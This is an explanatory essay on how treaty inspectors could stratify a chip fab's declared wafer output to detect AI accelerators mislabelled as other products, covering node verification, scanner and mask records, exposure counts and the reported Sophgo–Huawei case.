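# Dividing a chip fab's declared output into strata for treaty inspection sampling

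## What does a fab declare, and why would inspectors divide it into groups?

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that builds chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A small number of fabs make AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI systems. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would cap accelerator production or require monitoring of every new accelerator. Such an agreement needs inspectors who can compare what a fab made with what its operator declared.

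Inspectors cannot examine every wafer from a fab that makes tens of thousands a quarter, so they have to take a sample. Much depends on whether they treat the declared output as one pool or first divide it into groups, which groups they use, and how many wafers they take from each. Survey statisticians have worked on this kind of problem for about a century, and nuclear inspectors have their own version of it. Nobody appears to have published a solution for fabs, so anyone planning such an inspection has to borrow from those two fields and from what is known about how fabs run.

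### How a lot moves through a fab

Advanced fabs process wafers 300 millimetres (12 inches) across in batches called lots. Each lot holds up to 25 wafers and travels in a sealed carrier. When the fab starts a lot, its production software assigns a lot number and a process flow, which is the ordered list of manufacturing steps. The lot then moves from machine to machine for roughly two to four months. An advanced flow can have a thousand steps, though many are repeats. One machine lays down a film, a scanner projects a pattern onto it through a mask (a plate that carries the design of one layer), another machine etches the pattern, and a measuring tool checks the result. The cycle then repeats for the next layer.

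At the end of fabrication, each wafer carries a grid of chips, called dies. A wafer of phone processors holds several hundred. The largest accelerator dies cover around 800 square millimetres each, so only about 60 fit on a wafer.

The process flow determines what kind of transistors and wiring the lot receives, and therefore its technology node, or generation of manufacturing process. Node names such as "5 nm" are labels that no longer correspond to any dimension on the chip. The circuit those transistors form depends on the masks. Two products on the same node can therefore share most of their flow and differ mainly in their masks, which matters a great deal for cheating.

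The software logs the lot, machine, settings, mask and time for every step. Fabs keep these logs so that engineers can trace a bad batch to the machine that spoiled it. An inspectorate would mostly be asking for records that already exist.

No published agreement text lists what a fab would have to declare. Judging from the records fabs keep, a workable declaration would have one line per lot, with roughly these entries.

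| Entry | Content | Use to inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Lot and wafer numbers | Every lot, every wafer in it, start and finish dates | The list from which they draw the sample |
| Process flow | The route and its version | Shows the node, and so what the lot could contain |
| Product and mask set | The design that the lot carries | The reference for comparison with a selected wafer |
| Customer | The firm that ordered the lot | Comparison with orders and deliveries |
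| Tool history | The machine and time for each step | A test of whether the route fits the label |
| Losses and splits | Scrapped wafers, divided or merged lots | Makes the wafer count add up |
| Destination | The packaging plant or store | Follow-up after the lot leaves |

The sampling frame is the complete list of declared lots and wafers. No sampling method can select a wafer that is missing from the frame, so inspectors need separate checks that the frame is complete.

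### Accelerators under another product's name

In the violation considered here, an operator makes accelerators inside a declared fab and records them as something else. It might open eight lots under the product code of a phone processor, load accelerator masks at the scanners, and ship the finished wafers to a cooperative packaging plant as phone chips. These mislabelled wafers all appear in the declaration, so the sampling frame is still complete.

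Most published thinking about fab verification concerns a different problem, undeclared production. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could use a fab's floor area or number of lithography machines to bound how many chips it can make. The evasion they list for fab inspections is concealed manufacturing capability. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers three routes to secret production: under-reported output, undeclared machines at declared fabs, and undeclared fabs. His remedies at declared fabs include instruments on the machines, monitoring of the fab's purchases, and checkpoints around the site to detect undeclared shipments.

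These measures are sensible, but nearly all of them would fail to detect a mislabelled wafer. Such a wafer starts as a declared blank, uses declared time on declared machines, and leaves in a declared shipment, so the totals are still correct.

Tracking after the fab has the same weakness. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a chain of custody in which wafers, and later dies, pass securely from holder to holder until each finished accelerator is entered in a directory of owners. The last holder is responsible for anything that goes missing. But if a wafer is recorded as phone processors when it enters the chain, nobody will expect to find its chips in the accelerator directory or notice that they are absent.

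Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that a covert fab cannot make frontier AI chips today because it would be too large and complex to build in secret. If they are right, a state that wants undeclared accelerators has to get them from a fab that inspectors already know about. They also think that tracking every new AI chip from fabrication onward, and halting any fab where tracking fails, is enough to prevent uncontrolled acquisition. That conclusion depends on someone correctly identifying the AI chips when they are made.

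### What the agreement proposals say about fabs

Article VI of the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) covers chip production. Monitoring would start at fabrication and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips are in declared data centres. Production would halt at any facility where monitoring is not feasible. The treaty's governing council may also cap annual production of AI chips, which would give operators an incentive to evade the cap. The draft leaves the monitoring methods and the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex that has not yet been written.

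Scher and colleagues note that some of the processes that make AI chips also make others, such as phone chips. They think this is manageable because current AI accelerators are easy to recognise by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised units for multiplying matrices. That seems right for finished products, but in the fab only the matrix units are present, because a packaging plant later mounts the memory next to the processor in separate stacks. An inspector examining a bare wafer therefore has to go by the size and layout of the dies. The draft also leaves trade in non-AI chips between member states unrestricted, so AI chips that leave the fab under a false label can then move fairly freely.

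Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and marked three as including fab inspections: those by Wasil and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). Six of the eight include some form of chip production tracking. The November 2025 draft treaty is one of those six but is not marked for fab inspections, which fits with its leaving the methods to be decided later.

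Proposals that discuss inspections describe their purpose in more detail than their procedure. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) would have inspectors confirm that a fab stays under a production limit or makes only authorised designs. The check on designs comes closest to addressing mislabelled wafers. Wasil and colleagues mention checking a sample of chips, possibly midway through production, for required governance mechanisms. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that chipmakers know a lot about the designs they manufacture, and that independent teardowns can also reveal what a chip can do. The chipmaker's knowledge is little help when the chipmaker is the suspect. Teardowns are still useful in that case, but each covers only one chip, so someone has to choose which chips to examine.

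Labour is the main limit on inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections, including those of fabs, as deployable now, but notes that they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

The closest these proposals come to a sampling rule is a formula in Baker's appendix on inspection costs. He assumes that a violation needs 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips for a year, and he uses a deliberately high estimate of 2.5 billion chips for the world stock. Inspectors would then have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching a serious violation. The calculation treats all finished chips as one pool, with an equal chance of selection and no division by product or process. None of the proposals specifies how many wafers to sample from a fab, from which products, or on what grounds.

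### How varied the output is

A fab that made only one product would be simple to sample, but contract chipmakers, which manufacture other firms' designs, make many. TSMC, the largest, reports that in 2025 it made 12,682 products with 305 technologies for 534 customers, an average of about 24 products per customer and 42 per technology. Its annual capacity exceeded 17 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers. Divided evenly, that is some 1,300 wafers per product, or a little over 50 lots.

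These figures are for a company with more than a dozen fabs, and a single fab will have a much shorter list. Even so, the most obvious scheme, making every product its own group, would not work, because an inspectorate that can examine only 800 wafers cannot usefully spread them over thousands of products.

Sales by node show each process's share of revenue, not its share of the wafers that inspectors sample. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*, 2 nm chips brought in 8% of TSMC's revenue, 3 nm 33%, 5 nm 28% and 7 nm 10%, or 79% together. The article describes these as shares of total sales, while TSMC gives its comparable figure for 2025, 74% for 7 nm and below, as a share of wafer revenue.

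The gap between revenue share and wafer share could be wide, because a wafer on an advanced node sells for several times as much as one on an old node. If the ratio were five to one (an invented figure), the four advanced nodes, with 79% of the revenue, would account for only about 43% of the wafers. An inspectorate that sized its groups from financial reports would get them badly wrong, so it needs wafer counts from the declaration itself. It would also need new counts every quarter, because the 2 nm share had been only 3% three months earlier.

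The node also does not separate accelerators from other chips, so an accelerator could plausibly be passed off as one of many other products. TSMC offers versions of its 3 nm, 4 nm and 5 nm processes to makers of phone chips and to customers in what it calls high-performance computing. That category, which made up 58% of its revenue in 2025, includes AI accelerators, PC processors, consumer graphics chips and networking chips.

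### One pool or several

In a simple random sample, inspectors number all the wafers in the frame and select some at random, so that every possible selection of the chosen size is equally likely. In a stratified sample, they first divide the frame into non-overlapping groups, called strata, that together include every wafer. They then draw a separate random sample from each stratum. The share of a stratum's wafers that they examine is its sampling fraction, which can differ between strata.

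Statisticians usually stratify to make estimates more precise. If incomes differ sharply between town and country, for example, sampling each separately gives a better estimate of the national average than a single sample of the same total size. Stratifying a search for hidden wafers brings almost no such gain when the strata do not differ in any way that matters.

The example fab, which is invented, declares 80,000 wafers a quarter in 3,200 full lots. If 200 of these wafers were mislabelled, they would carry about 12,000 large dies. After some dies failed, the number left would be near the bottom of Baker's range. If inspectors examine a simple random sample of 800 wafers and recognise every mislabelled one in it, their detection probability, meaning the chance of finding at least one, is 86.6%.

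If inspectors stratify by something meaningless, such as the last digit of the lot number, and take 80 wafers from each of the ten equal strata, the detection probability is between 86.6% and 86.9%, depending on how the mislabelled wafers fall among the strata. These percentages come from counting the possible draws, not from a published source. Dividing the wafers this way leaves each mislabelled wafer's chance of selection unchanged at 1 in 100.

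How inspectors take wafers from lots matters far more. Suppose the 200 mislabelled wafers fill eight whole lots. If inspectors save effort by opening only 32 lots and examining all 25 wafers in each, they still examine 800 wafers, but the detection probability falls to about 8%. If they take one wafer from each of 800 lots, it rises to 90%. If the operator instead scatters the 200 wafers singly through 200 lots, the one-per-lot sample still has a detection probability of 86.6%. There is therefore a strong case for spreading the sample across lots, whether or not inspectors divide the output into strata.

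Dividing a fab's declared output into strata is useful when the groups differ, and they differ in at least four ways that affect the inspectors' search.

One reason to divide the output is that a mislabelled wafer is worth more to the operator on some nodes than on others. An accelerator made on a 3 nm flow does far more computing for its size and power than the same design on an old node, and there is little point in making one on the oldest nodes. Sampling the same fraction of wafers everywhere ignores this difference. With the five-to-one price ratio above, more than half of the sample would come from nodes older than 7 nm, where there is least to find. A simple random draw can also miss a small group. In the example fab, a product with 100 wafers would go unexamined in about 37% of quarters. That is a serious gap if those wafers are the best place to hide accelerators, though it is harmless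 if they are like any others.

Examining a wafer also costs more in some strata than in others, so the same budget covers more tests in the cheaper strata. Some tests leave the wafer usable, but others destroy dies or the whole wafer, and a wafer from a leading node costs many times as much as one from an old node. Pulling a production lot out of the line for inspection also delays a customer's order.

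Products also differ in how easily inspectors can identify them. A microscope should be enough to tell a wafer of small phone chips from a wafer of dies ten times the size, but telling an accelerator from a large graphics chip with a similar layout may require electrical tests or a layer-by-layer teardown. A wafer taken halfway through production is harder still to identify because it lacks most of its wiring. The identification probability is the chance that inspectors recognise a mislabelled wafer once they have selected it. It was 100% in the example above, but in practice it will vary with the product. A stratum where inspectors recognise only half of the mislabelled wafers they select needs about twice the sample for the same protection.

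Finally, other checks cover some strata better than others. If inspectors are also present at the packaging plant that receives a product, or can open the phones its chips are supposed to end up in, they have another chance to detect a false label. For wafers bound for a packaging plant that no inspector visits, the fab is the last good place to detect one, so inspectors should sample a larger fraction of those wafers at the fab.

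## Which properties of the process and the tools make reliable strata?

A declaration with one line per lot lets inspectors divide a quarter's wafers by node, process flow, building, machines used, or the product and customer named on the order. Nearly all of these are entries in a database kept by the operator under inspection.

Inspectors should define strata only by properties that meet two conditions. First, the property must place every wafer in exactly one stratum, because a wafer in two strata has two chances of selection and a wafer in none has no chance. Second, inspectors must be able to confirm the stratum of any wafer they pick without relying on the operator's word. They don't have to check every wafer, because an operator who moves wafers into a lightly sampled stratum risks discovery whenever inspectors draw one of them.

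Real output can break the one-stratum rule. TSMC is developing processes that bond a memory wafer to a logic wafer made at 55 nm, 6 nm or 3 nm, and the 55 nm version is already in production. A bonded pair can combine two process nodes. Engineers also split experimental lots partway through and send the wafers through different process flows. The agreement would need small rules for such cases, such as having inspectors count each wafer before bonding and classify wafers individually when a lot splits.

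### Confirming a wafer's node

The node is the obvious property to start with, since it largely determines how much computing an accelerator on the wafer could do. But inspectors can't rely on the node's name, because a manufacturer can change it without changing the process. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT did this when it renamed its 17 or 18.5 nm process 19 nm. US export controls had covered the process in 2022 because of its half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next. In 2023 a new method of calculating half-pitch put it outside the controls. An agreement that sorts wafers by node therefore has to define each node by dimensions that inspectors can measure, and specify how to measure them.

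Transistor type is the easiest feature to recognise. TSMC's 7, 5, 4 and 3 nm processes all use FinFETs, transistors whose channel is a thin upright fin of silicon. Its 2 nm process, which entered volume production in 2025, is its first to use nanosheets, where the gate wraps around a stack of thin horizontal sheets. The planned A16 process keeps the nanosheets and moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer. An inspector can tell 2 nm from 3 nm by looking at a transistor in cross-section, but can't tell 3 nm from 5 nm this way.

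Inspectors need to measure pitch, the distance from one repeated feature to the next, to separate the FinFET nodes. By commonly reported figures, gate pitch fell only from about 57 nm on TSMC's 7 nm process to about 48 nm on its main 3 nm versions, while the pitch of the tightest metal wiring fell from about 40 nm to about 23 nm. Metal pitch is therefore the better marker, especially because a node can offer designers more than one gate pitch.

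| Feature | What it separates | When it becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor type | Flat, fin and nanosheet generations | Early; nanosheet wafers start with alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium |
| Gate pitch | FinFET nodes, by a narrow margin | After the fab has patterned the gates |
| Tightest metal pitch | FinFET nodes, more clearly | After the lowest wiring layers |
| Number of metal layers | Little by itself | At the end of the flow |

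The number of metal layers is a weak marker of the node because customers choose it. Two products on one node can differ by several layers, and products on neighbouring nodes can have the same number. Counting the layers on a finished wafer is still useful, because the declared flow specifies how many there should be.

The most reliable measurement is a cross-section. A technician uses a focused ion beam to cut a slice less than 100 nm thick from a die, then images the slice in a transmission electron microscope. A pitch difference of a few nanometres is easy to see in the image. The method destroys at least one die and takes hours. A scanning electron microscope can measure lines from above without cutting the die, and fabs already use such instruments on production wafers, but it shows only the layer on the surface at the time. On a finished leading-edge wafer, a dozen or more metal layers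 cover the transistors, and the top ones are coarse enough to look similar on any node.

Fabs also measure pitch optically, from the way a grating of repeated lines scatters light. This is quick and does not damage the wafer. But the gratings usually sit in the narrow gaps between dies, and an operator could print 7 nm gratings around 3 nm circuits. Inspectors who want independent evidence should choose their own spot inside a die.

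A part-finished wafer can be harder to assign to a stratum. Before the first patterning steps, a wafer bound for 5 nm and one bound for 3 nm may look alike. Inspectors can check a wafer against its recorded progress. If the log shows that the gates are complete, the wafer should have gates at the pitch of the declared node. For wafers too early in the process to check this way, inspectors could seal the carrier or mark the wafer and look again some weeks later.

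None of these measurements will distinguish close variants of one process. TSMC's 3 nm list contains N3, N3E, N3P, N3X and N3C, plus automotive versions, and TSMC describes N4 as an enhanced version of N5. Inspectors could probably tell the 3 nm family from the 5 nm family with one good cross-section, but telling N3E from N3P would take detailed knowledge of TSMC's design rules and might not work even then. The stratum should therefore be the node family, with 4 nm counted under 5 nm and 6 nm under 7 nm. Each wafer then belongs to one stratum, and a laboratory that answers to the inspectorate can confirm which one.

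### What the process flow leaves open

The process flow divides a fab's output more finely than the node does. It can also seem more informative, because flows are long enough that each might be expected to leave an unmistakable trail through the fab. *Tool-to-Tool Matching Analysis Based Difference Score Computation Methods for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bharadwaja H., Jandial and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 500 to 1,200 steps for chip manufacturing.

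In practice, two lots on the same flow have different histories. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022) divides a lot's steps into tests, rework after failed tests or long waits, and main steps, which depend on the product's technology. An inspector therefore has to remove the tests and rework from a lot's history before comparing it with the declared flow. The remaining steps should follow the declared order of main steps, so a lot declared as 28 nm that went through the main steps of a 3 nm flow would stand out.

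Flow versions fail the confirmation half of the test. The operator writes, revises and numbers the flows, so it can create as many versions as it likes. TSMC's N4C, for example, has a simpler flow than N4P, but a laboratory would struggle to tell which of the two a wafer had followed. If inspectors made each version a stratum, an operator could edit a database to split a suspicious group of lots into small strata or merge it into a large one. Inspectors would do better to group flows by node family and keep the version number as a detail to check.

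More seriously, a flow, like a node, does not separate accelerators from other chips. TSMC, for example, offers N3P for both mobile and high-performance computing products. Patel and colleagues report that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC likewise uses its less advanced 7 nm-class technology to make both Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor and its Ascend 910B AI accelerator. An inspector who confirms that a wafer followed such a flow learns only that the wafer could carry accelerators.

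TSMC's N3X and N4X processes are partial exceptions. TSMC tailored N3X to high-performance computing and describes N4X as its first technology with that focus. A phone processor made on N3X would be unusual enough to justify a question. But an operator who wants to hide accelerators can make them on N3P, where phone processors are normal, and accept slightly slower chips.

Node family limits how much a wafer could be worth to a cheating operator, so inspectors can justify using different sampling fractions for strata based on it. Finer strata would require dividing each family by product or customer, and those labels are much easier to falsify.

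### Scanners, masks and lot histories

Tools are harder to use as strata because each wafer passes through so many of them, although they have the advantage that inspectors can visit them. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (Stöckermann, Südfeld et al., 2025) describes a public model of a large fab with 1,043 machines in 105 groups. The model's longest route has 632 steps, or about six visits per group if the visits were spread evenly. The paper also uses data from a real fab with over 1,000 machines and more than ten times as many products as the model's ten. If inspectors sorted such a fab's output by tool group, almost every wafer would belong to many groups at once.

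Tool group divides the output into strata only when inspectors tie it to one process step. For example, they can use "wafers whose gate layer was exposed in scanner group B" as a stratum if every flow in the frame has a gate layer, but not "wafers that went through scanner group B". If the fab exposed a wafer's gate layer twice, the last exposure determines its stratum.

Scanners are the sensible machines to stratify by, because they print the chip design onto the wafer. *Scheduling a Real-World Photolithography Area with Constraint Programming* (Deenen, Nuijten and Akcay, 2023) describes scheduling at the chipmaker Nexperia, where each layer of each lot needs a specific mask. There is only one copy of each mask because masks are so expensive to develop. Masks move between machines in pods that hold several at a time, and not every machine can do every job. The fab records each exposure,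 and the scanner also keeps a log of details such as the light dose and alignment measurements.

The scheduling constraints in Deenen and colleagues' model could also be used to test for forged records. In their model, two jobs that use the same mask cannot overlap, and if the mask moves between machines, the second job has to wait for the transfer. Suppose an operator exposes accelerator lots but logs them under the phone processor's masks. The false entries would have to fit into gaps in the phone masks' real schedule, with time for any transfers. On a busy product, the gaps may be too short. Spare copies of the phone masks would make the false entries easier to fit, so inspectors should count the copies.

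Inspectors can also learn about many wafers at once by examining a mask, because a single mask patterns the same layer on every lot of its product. They should not need an expert to tell whether a mask carries one very large die or a grid of small ones. However, an operator could show inspectors a set of compliant masks and use different ones in the scanners. Unannounced checks of masks already loaded in scanners would make this substitution riskier for the operator.

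Many fabs restrict which scanner a lot may use. Cho, Chung and colleagues (2017) write in *Two Boundary Based Dispatching Rule for On-Time Delivery and Throughput* that each machine has a natural bias that affects how well the patterns of successive layers line up, so most manufacturers impose a dedication constraint. Under this constraint, the machine that performs a lot's first exposure must also perform its later ones. Yu (2003), in *Machine Assignment, Order Releasing and Dispatching Policies in Photolithographic Area*, describes a looser version in which only the critical layers, those with the tightest alignment requirements, have to stay on one machine. Hassoun, Kopp and colleagues include the practice among the features a realistic fab simulation needs.

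Dedication is convenient for inspectors. Where a fab applies it strictly, the same scanner exposes all of a lot's critical layers, so the choice of layer hardly matters. Inspectors can also look for lots that switched scanners between critical layers, since those need an explanation. But dedication is a policy that the operator can relax, and when badly managed it leaves some machines overloaded and others idle, which is the problem Cho and colleagues' paper addresses.

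It is less clear whether inspectors can independently confirm which scanner was used on a wafer. The fab's database only records the operator's own claim. The scanner's log is somewhat better evidence, particularly if the manufacturer holds a copy. ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners that print the finest layers, so it could in principle supply those logs for every leading fab. If each scanner's bias is large enough to harm alignment, the pattern of small misalignments across a wafer might also indicate which scanner was used. This method would need testing, because it requires reference wafers from every scanner and fabs continually adjust their scanners to correct such errors.

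Fabs already link physical results to recorded histories when they trace faults. In the simplest approach, engineers list the lots with a defect and look for a machine that those lots share. If all twenty bad lots went through one etching machine and only a quarter of the good lots did, they suspect that machine. This works less well when routes vary and several machines contribute to the defect.

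In *Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression*, Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues (2025) built a more elaborate version. They took the histories of 787 wafers from a research fab in Albany, New York, covering hundreds of steps, and described each step by the manufacturing software's identifiers for machine, settings, tool type, layer and route. They then trained a model to predict a wafer's defect density from its history. A step's score is the change in the prediction when that step is added to the history of the steps before it. The scores add up to the difference between the starting prediction and the final one, so engineers can see how the predicted defect density builds up over the process. On one wafer with many defects, the two largest jumps in the prediction coincided with unusually long waits at particular tools.

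The predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with measured defect density when the model used only the identifiers, and 0.87 after the team added more process information and tuned the model. *Cross-Process Defect Attribution using Potential Loss Analysis* (Idé and Miyaguchi, 2025) has since extended the method to compare the best outcomes still possible from partial histories.

Because a wafer's true history predicts something measurable about it, inspectors could in principle measure a selected wafer's defects and check whether its declared history explains them. But I would not expect this to help much in detecting a mislabelled wafer.

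A lot with false masks but an otherwise genuine history would pass, and the model would have to learn from records the operator supplied.

Once inspectors have sorted the wafers by node family, sorting them again by scanner will usually gain little, because two identical scanners running the same flow are equally good places to hide accelerator production. The exception is a fab where the inspectorate's instruments cover only some scanners. An operator would then prefer to load accelerator masks into the uncovered machines, so the wafers from those machines should form their own stratum.

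### Counting exposures

Inspectors can also use scanner records without sampling. For each tool group, they multiply the number of declared wafers on each flow by the number of exposures that flow needs on that group, add up the results, and compare the total with the exposures the scanners logged. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker proposes putting instruments on chip-making machines or their power systems, which would give inspectors a count that does not come from the operator.

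Suppose that 20,000 of the example fab's 80,000 wafers a quarter follow 3 nm flows with 20 EUV exposures each, and that the other flows need none. The 20,000 wafers and 20 exposures are invented figures. The declared output accounts for 400,000 EUV exposures. If the operator makes 200 accelerator wafers on a 3 nm flow but records them as 28 nm chips among the other 60,000 wafers, the EUV scanners will log 4,000 more exposures than the declared output accounts for, an excess of 1%.

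Counting exposures by tool group matters because misdeclared wafers can be hard to detect in a fab-wide total. Deenen and colleagues report that wafers have from 10 layers for the simplest technologies to 40 for the most advanced, and that each layer requires at least one visit to lithography. At an average of 25 exposures per wafer, the example fab's whole output accounts for 2 million exposures. Declaring a 40-layer wafer as a 10-layer one leaves 30 exposures unexplained, so 200 such wafers leave 6,000 unexplained, which is 0.3% of the fab-wide total.

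Even the 1% excess is hard to distinguish from legitimate exposures. When a check after exposure finds a misaligned pattern, the fab washes off the light-sensitive coating and exposes the layer again. Fabs rarely publish how often they do this rework, so the rate below is an assumption. Fabs also run test wafers to check the scanners, and engineering lots to develop new processes. Hassoun and colleagues cite an estimate that engineering lots can make up as much as a third of lots in progress.

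| Source of EUV exposures in the quarter | Assumption | Exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Declared 3 nm production | 20,000 wafers × 20 | 400,000 |
| Rework | 1% to 3% of production exposures | 4,000 to 12,000 |
| Engineering lots | One third of all 3 nm wafers, run to the end | 200,000 |
| Mislabelled wafers | 200 wafers × 20 | 4,000 |

If inspectors know only that rework is between 1% and 3%, their uncertainty is 8,000 exposures, equivalent to 400 wafers, which is twice the number they are looking for. Engineering lots are a far bigger problem if the operator can leave them out of the declaration, though the figure in the table is an extreme case because many such lots stop early.

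Better records would narrow both gaps. Every genuine repeat exposure should follow a logged step that removed the old coating, so inspectors can match the two, and only unmatched exposures need explaining. The sampling frame should include engineering lots and test wafers like any others. The operator could still invent rework, but it would have to forge entries for several machines and keep the fab's rework rate plausible from quarter to quarter.

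Counting EUV exposures makes it harder to hide accelerators under an older node's label, but it cannot detect false labels within a node family, however good the records are. If the operator records the 200 accelerator wafers as phone processors on the same 3 nm flow, each wafer needs the same 20 exposures as a phone processor wafer, so there are no excess exposures to find. Inspectors still have to examine wafers to detect this kind of false label.

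Counting the scanner's flashes per wafer might help a little in detecting a substitution between accelerators and phone processors. Each flash exposes an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres. A very large accelerator die nearly fills that area, while the several dies on a phone-processor mask may cover less of it in total, in which case the wafer needs more flashes. The count could then reveal the substitution, but an operator who planned ahead would choose a phone processor whose layout needs the same number of flashes.

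### When tools and buildings change roles

All of this is harder in leading fabs because they keep changing. TSMC has told investors that it is converting some of its 5 nm capacity to 3 nm. A scanner could therefore process 5 nm wafers in the first half of a quarter and 3 nm wafers in the second. If inspectors had defined their strata in January by listing the machines used for each node, the list would then be wrong by March.

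Tools also serve several nodes at once. *Workload Balancing for Photolithography Machines in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues) describes machines with downward compatibility: those built for high-precision patterns can also process wafers that need less precision. A wafer whose finest layers went only through old scanners is therefore unlikely to be 3 nm, but a wafer that went through a new scanner could be almost any node. Inspectors can avoid most of this problem by classifying each wafer by its own measured features and processing history, regardless of the machine's official assignment at the time.

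Conversion also complicates the exposure count, because lots take months to finish. Suppose 3 nm lots take exactly one quarter, with their EUV exposures spread evenly over that time, and quarterly starts rise from 20,000 to 22,000 wafers at the beginning of a quarter. The wafers that finish in that quarter account for 400,000 exposures, but the scanners log 420,000 because they have also begun work on the larger group that will finish in the next quarter. The gap of 20,000 exposures equals 1,000 finished wafers, five times the violation in the example, even though no violation has occurred. Inspectors have to count exposures layer by layer, including those on lots still in progress at both ends of the quarter, instead of multiplying finished wafers by layers.

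A building does not change from one quarter to the next, but it can still be an unreliable stratum because wafers can move between buildings without anyone carrying them. Patel and colleagues report that an automated overhead track, which they call a wafer bridge, joins two of SMIC's fabs into what is, for production purposes, one continuous cleanroom. US regulators treat the two buildings as separate. One, which works on advanced logic for AI chips, is on the government's list of restricted entities. The other can import dual-use tools because it declares only older processes.

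The report dates from October 2024 and comes from a single research firm that argues for tighter export controls. Its evidence that the two fabs share work is largely the track itself, which is suggestive but does not show that wafers have crossed. Such links also have ordinary uses. TSMC, for example, describes extending its own automated handling to connect fab areas as a way to expand capacity.

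A track between buildings poses the same risk to an inspectorate whatever it was built for. A lot of wafers could start in the building with the older processes, move to the other building for its critical layers, and return to be finished under an old node's label. If each building had its own declaration, inspectors would find unexplained exposures on the receiving building's scanners, but its operator could attribute them to rework, and the home building's wafer count would still balance. Buildings joined by a track should therefore share one sampling frame and one exposure count, and the declaration should log every carrier that crosses between them.

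## How far can product and customer labels be trusted as strata?

Inspectors who want strata finer than node families must use the product and customer entries in the declaration, which can be false in two ways. The operator may knowingly record accelerators as phone processors, which is the violation considered so far. Or a customer may lie to the operator about who the chips are for or what they can do, and the operator then unknowingly repeats the lie in its declaration. Inspectors need different checks for the two cases, and the second has apparently already happened on a large scale.

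### What a false label costs the operator

Suppose that two customers of the example fab, A and B, each order 10,000 wafers on the same 3 nm flow. Inspectors consider A trustworthy, so they examine 50 of its wafers and 200 of B's. The operator wants to hide 200 accelerator wafers among one customer's 10,000. If it records them under B's name, inspectors have a 98% chance of selecting at least one. Under A's name the chance is 64%. (These figures are calculated for this example and assume that inspectors recognise every mislabelled wafer they select.)

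The operator gets that reduction by entering a different name. If inspectors had taken 125 wafers from each customer, the chance would have been 92% under either name. So a label that inspectors cannot confirm should not determine how heavily they sample. They can still divide the sample by customer so that each one gets some attention, as long as the sampling fraction is roughly the same for every customer in a node family.

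A false customer name does carry some risk for the operator. If the operator adds 200 wafers to a real customer's account, that customer's purchase records will show 200 fewer wafers than the fab's, and inspectors who can see both sets of records may notice. But the operator can avoid this by choosing a customer that cooperates, or by setting up a company to act as the customer.

A false product code is riskier for the fab than a false customer label, because the product determines the masks, and so the size and layout of the dies, which inspectors can compare with the wafer. A die looks the same whoever ordered it, so the customer label fails the condition that inspectors can confirm a wafer's stratum independently.

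### The Sophgo dies

US trade restrictions have barred TSMC from supplying the Chinese electronics company Huawei since September 2020. In autumn 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B AI accelerator and found a TSMC die inside, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2025). The chip came from an Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. TSMC denied delivering anything to Huawei after September 2020, and Huawei denied ever bringing the 910B to market.

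The declared customer was reportedly Sophgo, a Chinese AI chip designer. Two unnamed people told Reuters that the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B (The Japan Times, 2025). Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC, according to TechSpot's summary of the same reporting. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the teardown, and the US government blacklisted the company in January 2025, according to Verdict.

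The teardown is physical evidence that a TSMC die reached Huawei. The evidence for Sophgo's role is weaker because public accounts of it rely largely on anonymous sources.

TSMC reportedly made nearly 3 million of these chips (TelecomLead, *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip*). At 60 to 100 dies per wafer, that is about 30,000 to 50,000 wafers before allowing for defects, or at least 150 times the 200 mislabelled wafers in the example fab.

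The US Department of Commerce opened an investigation, and in April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle it. US rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. Cao (2025) wrote in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* that it was then unclear how or when the matter would end. As of early December 2026, neither TSMC nor the department appears to have announced a settlement or penalty.

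Suppose an inspectorate had been sampling this output by customer while TSMC was making the dies. If production was spread evenly over 2023 and 2024, TSMC made roughly 4,000 to 6,000 of these wafers a quarter. At the example fab's rate of 1 wafer in 100, inspectors would have selected about 40 to 60 every quarter, and they would almost certainly have had Sophgo wafers to examine within weeks.

An inspector who compared a selected wafer with its declared design might still have found nothing wrong. If TechSpot's account is right, the dies matched the design that Sophgo had submitted, and Sophgo really had placed the order.

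Taking more wafers would have helped little, because a misleading reference design causes the same error on every wafer. If inspectors had instead had an independent 2% chance of recognising the problem on each wafer, examining 50 would have given them a 64% chance of recognising it.

A sample stratified by customer would have caught a different deception, in which TSMC itself put some other design on wafers booked to Sophgo. It would also have ensured that inspectors looked at a customer with a small share of the fab's output.

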